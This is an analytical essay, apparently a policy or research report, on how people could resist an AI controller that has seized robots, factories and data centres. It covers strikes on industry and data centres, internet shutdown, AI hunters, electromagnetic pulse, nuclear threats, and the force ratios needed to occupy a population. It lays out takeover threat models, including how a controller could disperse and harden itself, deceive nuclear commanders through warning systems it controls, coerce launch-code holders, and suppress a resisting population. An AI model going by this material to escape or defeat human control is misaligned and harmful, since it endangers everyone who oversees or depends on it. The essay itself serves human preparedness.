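| Data centres | Mostly in the United States and China | Months for servers, often years for a new site |
| Electric power | Many power stations, few makers of large transformers | About two and a half years for a large transformer |
| Advanced chips | Mostly Taiwan | Over three years for the first Arizona plant of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker |
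| Motor magnets | 94 percent from China | Nearly three years from groundbreaking to trial production at a new Texas plant |
| Communications | Hundreds of cables, over 1,000 exchange points | Usually days or weeks for a broken cable |

These losses would affect the controller at very different speeds. A data centre that loses grid power stops when its backup generators run out of fuel, usually within a day or two unless trucks bring more. A magnet shortage takes weeks to disrupt factories. China restricted exports of several rare-earth materials in April 2025, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets. Existing chips would last for years, so losing the chip plants would stop the controller from expanding but would hardly weaken it during a short war.

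People need most of these things too. If they destroyed the best chip plants, they would have no new chips for their own drones, so holding the plants would be better than bombing them. Concentrated production also helps whichever side controls it. If the controller ran China's magnet plants, people elsewhere would run short of magnets for motors.

### What happened when armies bombed industry

In 1945 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined German records to assess the effects of Allied bombing. It found that German arms output had roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944, even as the bombing grew heavier.

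American bombers attacked Germany's ball-bearing plants because engines and vehicles need bearings and about half of Germany's came from around Schweinfurt. After the first raid, in August 1943, production there fell to 35 percent of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four months. German managers used the time to move machinery elsewhere, draw on stocks and redesign equipment to use fewer bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no sign that essential war production had suffered.

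Attacks on synthetic fuel plants worked much better. Production fell from 316,000 tons a month before the raids began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. Repair crews worked just as hard as at Schweinfurt. Thousands of workers had Leuna, the largest plant, partly running about 10 days after the first raid and back to 75 percent of capacity by early July. But the bombers kept returning, and Leuna's output averaged 9 percent of capacity over the rest of the war.

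Ukraine's drone campaign against Russian oil refineries has had results between these two. Reuters calculated that almost 14 percent of Russia's refining capacity was shut down at the end of March 2024, and only about 10 percent two weeks later. In 2025 Ukraine struck far more often and at times shut down as much as a fifth of capacity. But Reuters reported in November that Russia had refined only about 3 percent less oil over the year, because companies repaired damage quickly and started up spare units.

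A simple formula explains much of the difference. If attackers disable *s* plants a month, each repair takes *T* months, and there are *N* plants of equal size, then the share out of action at any time is about

s × T ÷ N

as long as attackers hit only working plants. Suppose a controller has 60 motor plants and people disable five a month. If repairs take one month, about five plants are down at any time, or 8 percent. If repairs take six months, 30 are down, which halves production.

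Strikes would do the most damage while the controller still relied on human repair crews. Russian refinery workers wanted their plants running again, but crews who refused to work or worked slowly would prolong every repair without another drone attack.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

The first good evidence on how a large data centre company copes with bombing came in 2026. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran hit the sites again over the following weeks. Much of the damage came after the explosions, from fires, the water used to put them out and broken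 cooling systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months later Amazon still had not restored its Bahrain operation and had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three UAE zones. But most customers were working again, because they had restored backups or copied their data to other regions.

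Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had six major data centres and regularly practised losing one, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three. Russians couldn't order taxis, make payments or read their email, and after the third strike Yandex's cloud business had no spare capacity left to move work to.

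Some services began returning the same day, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). By 29 October Yandex had restored the main functions of all the services, the Russian business daily Vedomosti (2026) reported. About 3 percent of the affected cloud customers' data was permanently lost, but The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) notes that customers with automated backups lost nothing. Replacing the equipment will take longer, and an industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) expected some deliveries to take up to six months.

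In both cases, software recovered much faster than hardware. An AI controller would be at least as good at recovering software as Yandex's customers, since it could keep copies of itself on many continents. Bombing would be very unlikely to destroy every copy, but it could reduce the number that run at once.

That reduction might matter less than it seems if the robots can think for themselves. A controller with 7 million copies that lost 90 percent of its computing power would still have 700,000 copies to plan with. But if those copies also had to steer a million robots from the data centres, one copy to each robot, 300,000 robots would stop and no copies would be left to plan. Data centres are therefore a much better target when the controller steers its robots remotely.

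OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, argues that armies will treat data centres as effective strategic targets from now on. The main reasons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, are that data centres are large, can't move, and take a lot of money and labour to rebuild. Yandex's supercomputers also ran on American chips that Russia can't easily buy. However, both articles appeared within days of Ukraine's strikes, and most of the documented disruption was to civilian life, while Russia's army kept fighting.

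### Threatening sabotage in advance

States could threaten such attacks before any AI takes over. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected that if one state raced to build AI far beyond its rivals', the rivals would fear that it might dominate them or lose control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and bombing data centres if nothing else worked. If every state expected this, none would try to race ahead. The three called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described relations between the great powers. They also suggested building data centres far from cities,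 so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country that launches a nuclear attack can be sure of terrible retaliation, but sabotage might only delay an AI project, and bombing another great power's data centres could start a war. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may also be unable to see how far a rival has got. If progress comes from better algorithms, there may be no new building for a satellite to photograph. A state might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that large AI projects are difficult to hide from spies.

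The events of 2026 support the critics a little more than the proposal. They confirmed that cheap drones can reach data centres and disable them for months. But Ukraine struck Yandex in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, so the prospect of retaliation hadn't stopped Russia. The two countries were already at war, though, and neither was close to building the kind of AI that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind.

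The proposal is also aimed at governments, so it would help mainly by preventing a takeover. The preparations might still be useful after one, because a state that had studied how to disable a rival's AI project would have plans and trained people ready, provided it hadn't given that job to the AI that took over.

### Shutting down the internet

If the controller's data centres were scattered around the world, people might try to cut the links between them. Vermeer examined electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that hunt other AI as responses to a dangerous AI that had spread worldwide. The paper covers only measures the United States could take quickly and alone.

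An internet shutdown would probably fail because traffic has many ways around any break. To stop traffic from being routed, people would need to control most of the big network companies at the same time, and many of those are outside the United States. Taking down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses would have little effect at first, because networks keep their own copies, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the exchange points would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and companies' private cables would still carry some traffic. Vermeer judged it impossible to complete a physical disconnection quickly enough to be useful.

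A partial internet shutdown could still slow the controlling AI, because a few busy exchange points handle a disproportionate share of traffic. It would interfere more with copying the AI than with sending orders. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second, but short orders would still get through.

If the internet were shut down, people would lose payment systems, many hospital and utility systems, and their best way of organising. Vermeer adds that a shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from each site without the internet to coordinate the work.

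### Sending AI to hunt AI

Vermeer thought AI tools were somewhat more promising than the other options, though still highly speculative. One tool, which Vermeer called digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing time, leaving less for the hostile AI. The other would hunt for the hostile AI on each machine and delete it.

An AI sent to hunt the hostile AI must be capable enough to beat an adversary that adapts, yet stay under human control. Vermeer suspected that nobody could achieve both. Restrictions that keep the hunter obedient might make it too slow or too predictable to win. Without those restrictions, people would have released a second AI that can break into computers and spread by itself. A built-in off switch could also leave the hunter vulnerable, because the hostile AI might find and use it.

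The dilemma is less severe if the enemy is only human-level, since the hunter wouldn't need superhuman abilities. But people in this scenario have already lost control of one human-level AI, and they would be building the second in a hurry. Vermeer thought the hunter's advantage in computing power might decide the contest, because it would have whole data centres while the hostile AI stole what it could from scattered devices. That advantage would be reversed if companies and governments had already handed the data centres to the controller.

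Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025) similarly warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment in general may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

### Shared faults

A shared fault is a flaw present in every copy of a system, so a single cause can disable them all. Such faults are much more likely when the copies are identical. Suppose each robot design has a 1 percent chance each year of revealing a flaw that stops every robot built to it. A controller that uses one design then has a 1 percent chance each year of losing its whole fleet. Splitting the fleet evenly between two unrelated designs leaves the average loss unchanged, but it lowers the chance of losing everything in the same year to 1 in 10,000 and raises the chance of losing half to about 2 percent.

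A patch for a shared fault can reach every machine that can still receive it almost at once, but someone has to fix the others in person. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to restart them one at a time. CrowdStrike needed about 10 days to get 99 percent of its customers' machines back online.

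If a faulty update stops robots in a fleet, the robots needed to repair them might have stopped for the same reason. A careful controller would therefore update a small part of the fleet first and keep some robots on older software to rescue the rest. However, this would also slow the spread of protection against a new kind of attack.

A fault that lasted a day might not give people enough time to destroy most of the robots. In the attrition example, 700,000 soldiers destroy 7,000 robots a day, and the factories build 5,000. If all 100,000 robots froze and became five times as easy to destroy, the soldiers would destroy only 35,000 before the patch arrived. They would gain far more by using the day to reach the factories or switch off the controller's computers, but they would need to be close by already and know that the fault had happened.

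Some large failures seem likely. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that when a system has many interacting parts and little slack, failures will eventually combine in ways that no one foresaw, whatever safety devices its builders add. An AI that ran factories, grids and an army as one system would fit that description well. But humans could not choose when such an accident happened, and human-level AI with millions of copies could search its own software for flaws at least as thoroughly as its enemies could.

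### How the controller could protect itself

Most of these weaknesses would shrink if the controller had time to prepare. The table again covers the 60 motor plants and assumes five attacks a month. Repairs take six months unless noted otherwise.

| Preparation | Plants out of action | Share of production lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Dispersal into 120 plants of half the size | 30 of 120 | 25% |
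| Hardening and spare parts that cut repairs to two months | 10 of 60 | 17% |
| Air defence that stops four attacks in five | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| All three | 2 of 120 | 2% |

The effects multiply. To keep half the production down against all three, people would have to launch 150 attacks a month instead of five.

Each protection has a drawback. Dispersing its factories made Germany depend more heavily on railways to carry parts between them, and the bombing survey judged the later attacks on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Chip plants are much harder to divide than bearing workshops because one lithography machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

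The hardening of data centres has already begun. *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Russia may also move some underground, and *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE is considering the same. A bunker protects servers from drones, but it still needs electricity and cooling, which usually depend on equipment at the surface.

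Air defence can inflict losses heavy enough to stop further attacks, as it did for four months at Schweinfurt. This is harder against cheap drones, because attackers can afford to lose most of them and defenders may run out of interceptors. A controller guarding 120 plants would also have to spread its defences more thinly, so the last row of the table is somewhat optimistic.

Putting the AI inside each robot would remove the dependence on data centres and radio links, but it would take far more advanced chips, which come from the most concentrated part of the industrial base. Anyone who captured a working robot might also get a copy of the AI that runs it, which human engineers could study for faults shared by all the other robots.

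The controller could make nearly all of these preparations openly while people still trusted it, because companies also want backup sites, spare parts and protected data centres. An AI that rebelled early would face attacks on a few large sites, and repair crews might not come to work. If it had prepared for years, people and machines would compare roughly as follows.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
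| Replacement time | About 20 years from birth to fighting age, or a few months to train an adult | Very short while factories run and parts last, but years for a lost chip plant |
| Dispersal | Already live almost everywhere and can farm locally | Robots and software spread easily, while chip and magnet plants don't |
| Supply needs | Water within days, food within weeks | Electricity within hours or days, motors and batteries within months, chips within years |
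| Recovery | Many wounds heal without spare parts, but a population takes decades to double | Backups restore software in hours to weeks, while damaged sites take months or years |

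## Nuclear weapons and electromagnetic pulse as human options

The drones that hit Yandex's data centres in October 2026 carried conventional explosives, and some services began returning the same day. A nuclear strike on the same buildings would leave nothing to repair. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere could also damage electronics across a region without hitting anything on the ground. Nine states own about 12,000 warheads, which give people great destructive power if they can still use them.

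### Who could still fire

As far as outsiders know, every nuclear-armed state relies on people to launch its weapons. An American president can order a launch alone, but crews in missile bunkers, submarines and aircraft have to check that the order is genuine and then carry it out. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. British crews could therefore launch their missiles even if every network had failed. But the letters are about a nuclear attack on Britain, and a commander who lost contact with London when it hadn't been attacked might have no instructions that apply. Russia's Perimeter system probably depends least on people. The Soviet Union built it to pass on launch orders if a strike killed the leadership, and it isn't publicly known how much of it is automatic.

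The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a person to select the target and authorise the attack, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop it. The United States has made the most specific promise. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them. Russia said only that human judgment plays a "decisive role", which could leave room for a lot of automation.

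US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Nobody can enforce these promises, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states don't share a definition of human control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States, Britain and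 France voted against it, although they had jointly promised much the same in 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime".

These promises would help in a war against an AI controller only if they had led people to keep trained crews, independent radios and paper procedures in place until the AI stopped obeying.

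### When warnings and orders pass through AI

A crew can have complete control of its missiles and still be misled about what is happening. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (Shanahan, 2026), retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan distinguished authority over nuclear forces from the hardware and software that support it. He thought the greatest danger might come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", even if nobody gave it authority to launch.

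AI is already entering these systems. Early warning is partly automated, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and better AI could change how software processes and checks warnings before people see them. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that AI could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that software might give commanders a list of responses that omits the best ones.

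Most of this concerns AI that makes mistakes or that people trust too much, but a hostile AI controller with the same access could mislead people deliberately. It could hide its own preparations, blame a rival state for them, or report an attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the false alarm of 1983 because he had his own reasons to doubt the computer. An officer whose satellite images, radar and phone calls all passed through the same AI would have nothing independent to check them against.

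People would therefore need at least one source of warning and one route for orders that the controlling AI couldn't alter. The Arms Control Association suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Those might stop an accident, but they would do little against an AI that maintained the command system and could remove them. A separate radio network with human operators would be slower but harder to corrupt.

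### The three parts of an electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces a burst of electromagnetic energy called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP. Engineers divide it into a fast part (E1), a middle part (E2) and a slow part (E3).

E1 begins when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules. Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and their sudden movement sends a sharp pulse towards the ground. E3 comes from a disturbance of that field, which produces voltages in long loops of wire such as power grids, according to *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022). The table uses field strengths from *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) and durations from Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

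| Part | Timing | Strength at the worst location | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Rises in 2.5 billionths of a second | 50,000 volts per metre | Electronics, especially on long cables |
| E2 | A millionth to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per metre | Very little; it resembles nearby lightning |
| E3 | A second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Power grids and large transformers |

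E1 and E3 damage different things because E3 needs a long wire to induce a high voltage. E1 can induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. At 35 volts per kilometre, E3 would induce less than a thousandth of a volt in the same wire, but 7,000 volts along a 200-kilometre power line. That voltage drives a nearly steady current through transformers built for alternating current, which can overheat them and make the grid's voltage collapse. So E3 can't harm an unplugged drone, but it can cut off the electricity that recharges it.

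### Starfish Prime

Most of what the public knows about electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons comes from tests in the early 1960s. On 9 July 1962, in the Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, the pulse set off burglar alarms, tripped circuit breakers and put out over 300 streetlights, according to HDIAC, a US defence information centre. It also cut communications between Kauai and the other islands.

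Only about 3 percent of Oahu's more than 10,000 streetlights failed, although some later writers described this as a major electrical disaster. *Did high-altitude EMP cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, found that the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) was strong enough to blow the fuses. The voltage that built up in each circuit depended partly on the direction the circuit ran, which fits with only some of the lights failing.

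The mild damage in Hawaii is only slightly reassuring, because Hawaii was far from the explosion and the electronics of 1962 were much tougher than modern chips. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan in 1961 and 1962 reportedly damaged communications and power supplies.

Starfish Prime did more harm in space than on the ground. Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and they damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Thousands of satellites are in orbit today, and after a similar explosion, an AI that steered its robots by satellite could lose many of those links. So could people who had cut the internet cables and were using satellites instead.

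### The 2019 study of the power grid

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members supply about 90 percent of US electricity, spent three years testing equipment and modelling the effects of HEMP on transmission systems. EPRI (2019) reported that E1 could damage the digital relays that detect faults, mainly through surges in the cables attached to them. It found that E1 and E3 together could black out a region but would not bring down the whole national grid. An EPRI assessment of E3 alone found that a collapse could affect an area of "several states or larger". The institute expected minimal damage to large transformers.

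EPRI also expected the grid to recover about as fast as it does from other large blackouts, but only if utilities had already protected their equipment against E1 with measures such as shielded cables, surge suppressors and fibre optics. Without these, recovery could take longer, and EPRI was unsure how damaged relays and generator controls would behave in a real event.

Participants in an American electromagnetic defence task force praised the tests but thought the conclusions were too comforting. They warned in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) that the grid would not get effective protection if the government relied on those conclusions. EPRI's own Randy Horton said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that the institute had looked only at transmission, whereas a HEMP "would hit everything".

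If EPRI is roughly right, one explosion would cause a regional blackout lasting perhaps days or weeks. Many data centres there would be down for most of that time. Water works and hospitals would also lose power, and some patients would die before it was restored.

### RAND's four assumptions

Vermeer's November 2025 analysis for RAND, which also covered an internet shutdown, asked whether HEMP could stop a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer concluded that it would be a viable option only if four things were true:

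- the pulse did enough damage to the AI's equipment
- people had enough suitable weapons
- the AI suffered more than people did
- other nuclear powers did not retaliate

Buildings make the damage very hard to predict. Metal siding with no windows cuts the field about tenfold, so a one-centimetre wire inside would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry also help, though less. Large computing sites often have walls that protect well, and many modern devices have some built-in protection against static electricity. Vermeer thought nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse. Robots outdoors would get the full field, so HEMP would probably do more harm to a controller's patrols than to its data centres or reserves.

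The number of weapons depends on how strong a field people need. One burst can reach more than a million square kilometres, but the field is weak over most of that area. It exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimated that strong fields across the contiguous United States, which covers about 8 million square kilometres, would take roughly 50 to 100 bursts. A tenth of the world's land is 15 million square kilometres, so covering it would take

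15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 bursts.

The United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads, so in principle they could meet this condition. But people could use only the weapons that the controller had not taken over, and not every missile and warhead would suit the purpose. Attacking only a short list of important sites would require far fewer warheads.

A pulse might not hurt the AI more than it hurts the people fighting it. Suppose a fifth of the 100,000 robots in the earlier attrition example are outdoors, and the pulse disables half of those and 5 percent of the rest. The AI loses 14,000 robots, and the army needed to beat it shrinks from 700,000 soldiers to 672,000. But if the pulse also ruins enough of the army's drones and radios to make each soldier 10 percent less effective, the army needs 737,000 soldiers, which is 37,000 more than if people had not used nuclear weapons.

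If the blackout stops the robot factories, however, 700,000 of these weakened soldiers would destroy the remaining fleet in about two weeks. Most of the military value of HEMP therefore comes from cutting off electricity, which people may be able to do with far less destruction. Vermeer similarly said that when targets are known, authorities might prefer to cut power to a cluster of data centres or to a region.

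The most dangerous uncertainty is whether other countries would retaliate. A country that fired nuclear weapons over others to disable an AI would appear to be starting a nuclear war. It would first have to convince them otherwise, over communications that the AI might be tampering with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which players acted as the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players badly needed to know who was behind the attack. Foreign governments that detected an American missile launch would need to know this too, and would have only minutes to find out.

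Vermeer judged it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. Even if the conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 24 percent. The odds would be better against an AI that controlled a single country, because people would need fewer bursts and could consult neighbouring countries beforehand.

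### Nuclear strikes on the AI's sites

Nuclear weapons could also destroy particular factories and data centres. They could reach bunkers that would survive drone attacks and hit many sites within an hour. In the earlier example of 60 motor plants, five successful conventional attacks a month kept production at half its normal level. Nuclear strikes on all 60 would stop production until the controller built new plants, which might take years. Dispersal would still help the controller, since destroying 600 small workshops would take ten times as many strikes as destroying 60 plants.

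The main objection to nuclear strikes is that many people live near the targets. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, has one of the world's largest groups of data centres and more than 400,000 residents. If each of 60 strikes killed 20,000 people, 1.2 million would die. That is 12 times the number of soldiers that the winning army of 750,000 lost in the attrition example, although that army still had to stop the factories.

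Nuclear strikes alone wouldn't return control to people. Robots and copies of the AI outside the target areas could survive. Soldiers would still have to take the territory, and radioactive fallout would make that harder.

### Fallout and nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions near the ground throw up radioactive dust. Its radiation falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so a level of 100 after one hour drops to about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. People can often survive by staying in a good shelter for those two weeks.

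Robots may not need to shelter from fallout. A radiation dose of about 4 gray kills roughly half the people who receive it without medical care, while many ordinary chips keep working after 50 gray or more. For days after a nuclear strike, they could cross ground that would kill soldiers. Fallout around a damaged factory might protect it from a human assault while robots dug out the equipment.

Nuclear winter would be far worse for people. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University estimated that more than 2 billion people could starve after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise that high, and a 2018 Los Alamos National Laboratory study found a much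 smaller effect from a regional war. Strikes on isolated factories would start fewer fires than strikes on cities, and HEMP bursts in space would start almost none directly, but retaliation for either could burn cities.

World grain stocks would feed everyone for about six months at best. Machines don't need food, and although solar panels would produce less under the soot, nuclear, gas and coal plants could keep running as long as they had fuel and maintenance. A self-sufficient AI could therefore survive a nuclear winter that killed most of its opponents, but an AI that still needed human miners and repair crews would be in trouble too, because those workers would be starving.

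### An AI controller with nuclear weapons

So far only people have had nuclear weapons. In the late-stage scenario Shulman described, where a largely automated military stops obeying humans, the AI controlling it might have some too. Seizing a missile base wouldn't be enough for the AI to launch anything, because a launch still requires human crews and codes, but it might deceive or coerce the people who have the codes. It might not need its own arsenal if it could convince a nuclear state that another country was attacking.

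If both sides could launch nuclear weapons, people would risk losing their families and cities, while the AI would risk losing factories, chips and power stations. Its software could survive in backups on several continents, so the loss of one data centre would matter little to it. People could deter it only by threatening a large share of the industry it needs.

That threat could be strong for many years, because the AI's machines would gradually wear out without new supplies of advanced chips and motor magnets. Destroying cities would also kill workers it needs. The AI becomes less vulnerable as it builds spare plants and stops needing human labour, while people remain as vulnerable as before.

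Human threats may also be hard to believe. A president who threatens to bomb factories in Ohio is threatening Americans, which gives the controller reason to doubt that the president would do it. A foreign government would find such a strike easier to carry out, but it might not want to risk its own cities to free another country.

Two arsenals would also make war by mistake more likely. If either side thought the other could destroy its weapons in a first strike, it would have a reason to fire early. Missile submarines reduce that pressure because they are hard to find. But people and the controller would have no treaty, no shared warning centre and no experience of reading each other's signals. Because the controller could decide in seconds, people might prepare their own forces to launch faster.

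### What a threat could obtain

Threatening a nuclear strike leaves hospitals and power stations standing, so it can sometimes achieve something that carrying out the strike would destroy. The threat will work only if giving in costs the controller less than the harm it expects from refusing. Let C be the share of its capacity that a concession would cost, L the share that a strike would destroy, and q the chance, in the controller's view, that people would go through with it. If capacity is all it cares about, it should agree when

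C < q × L

If the controller faces a 10 percent chance of a strike that would destroy 80 percent of its capacity, it should make any concession that would avert the strike and reduce its capacity by less than 8 percent. Such concessions might include returning a city's water and electricity to human operators or letting inspectors into some of its factories.

It wouldn't cover surrender. If the controller would lose everything by surrendering, then C is 100 percent, and it would lose less even from a certain strike. Softer terms could reduce the loss from surrender. Suppose people offered to keep some copies running under supervision, so that the controller would lose only 60 percent. It should then accept if it thought the chance of a strike was above 75 percent. To make a threat that believable, people would probably have to be ready to carry it out, and they might then have to do so.

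The controller would also have to believe that giving in would prevent the strike. If it expected people to attack anyway as soon as it had weakened itself, it would refuse even small demands.

People would get the most from a threat early on, while the controller still depended on a few exposed plants. Once it had dispersed enough that a strike would destroy only 20 percent of its capacity, it would have reason to give up only 2 percent of its capacity to avoid a 10 percent chance of a strike. People might therefore do best to demand an early limit on new factories and robots, which would keep the threat from weakening. Getting the water supply back would help them sooner, but the controller could take it away again once the missiles no longer posed much of a threat.

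## Whether machines could hold down a resisting population

An army can defeat its opponents in battle and still fail to keep control of a country. In 1960 France had 500,000 troops in Algeria. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study of 89 insurgencies, reports that only a few thousand insurgents were still operating inside the country by then, yet France gave up Algeria two years later. An AI controller that had defeated every human army would still have to make people work for it, or at least keep them away from its mines and power lines.

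Even governments that beat an insurgency often fail to hold down the population afterward. The Dupuy Institute's *Insurgencies, Civil Conflicts, And Messy Endings* counts 42 government successes among 83 conflicts since the Second World War, but about a third of those successes didn't bring stability or didn't last.

### The rule of 20 per 1,000

Military planners often assume that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. The rule comes from the RAND researcher James Quinlivan. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argued that the force needed depends on the size of the population and hardly at all on the number of insurgents, because most of the force guards places and controls movement instead of hunting fighters.

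The United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people. India used 5.7 soldiers and police per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab. Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952 and kept about the same ratio in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. In 1995 Quinlivan called such cases "suggestive rather than definitive". In a 2003 article, quoted in the blog post *three not so easy pieces contd this* (2003), he wrote more firmly that successful strategies had needed at least 20 per 1,000.

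Few cases support that number. RAND quotes the researcher Peter Krause, who pointed out that only Malaya and Northern Ireland were successes at 20 per 1,000. Punjab and occupied Germany became stable with fewer than 10, while France failed in Algeria with more than 20. The Malaya figure also leaves out a part-time Home Guard of 210,000 local people, not all of them armed. Counting them would raise the ratio to 58 per 1,000. In *Troop Density*, McGrath analysed seven past operations and arrived at about 13 per 1,000.

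Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010) compared 41 campaigns in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* and found that larger forces did better. Governments lost 4 of the 25 campaigns in which they had more than 20 troops per 1,000 people in the area of fighting, and 10 of the other 16. They estimated that a government has an even chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 people and a 75 percent chance with 40. But they counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents failed to win militarily, and denying insurgents a military victory is much easier than governing.

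Other researchers count troops per insurgent instead of troops per inhabitant. The Dupuy Institute found that governments with more than 10 troops per insurgent nearly always won. But Britain lost Cyprus despite having 110 troops per insurgent. Indonesia defeated an Islamist rebellion with no more than three, mainly by working with villagers.

Inaccurate counts of security forces make all these ratios less reliable. In 2004 the official total for Iraq's security forces included nearly 74,000 building guards, many of whom did little or never came to work, and police who did not exist. An AI controller would know how many of its robots were working. By 2007 Iraqi and foreign forces together exceeded 20 per 1,000 residents, and violence fell sharply. But nearly 100,000 Sunni Iraqis, many of them former insurgents, had also joined militias on the government's side around then, so nobody can tell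 how much the extra troops contributed.

### 164 million robots

Applied to everyone alive, Quinlivan's rule gives

8,200,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 164 million.

That is roughly six times the number of soldiers in the world's armed forces. But robots don't sleep, so each one might cover three eight-hour shifts, and the controller could then manage with about 55 million robots.

| Basis | Per 1,000 people | Needed for 8.2 billion | If each covers three shifts |
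|---|---|---|---|
| American policing in peacetime | 2.3 | 19 million | 6 million |
| McGrath's figure | 13.3 | 109 million | 36 million |
| Even chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 16 | 131 million | 44 million |
| Quinlivan's rule | 20 | 164 million | 55 million |
| 75 percent chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 40 | 328 million | 109 million |

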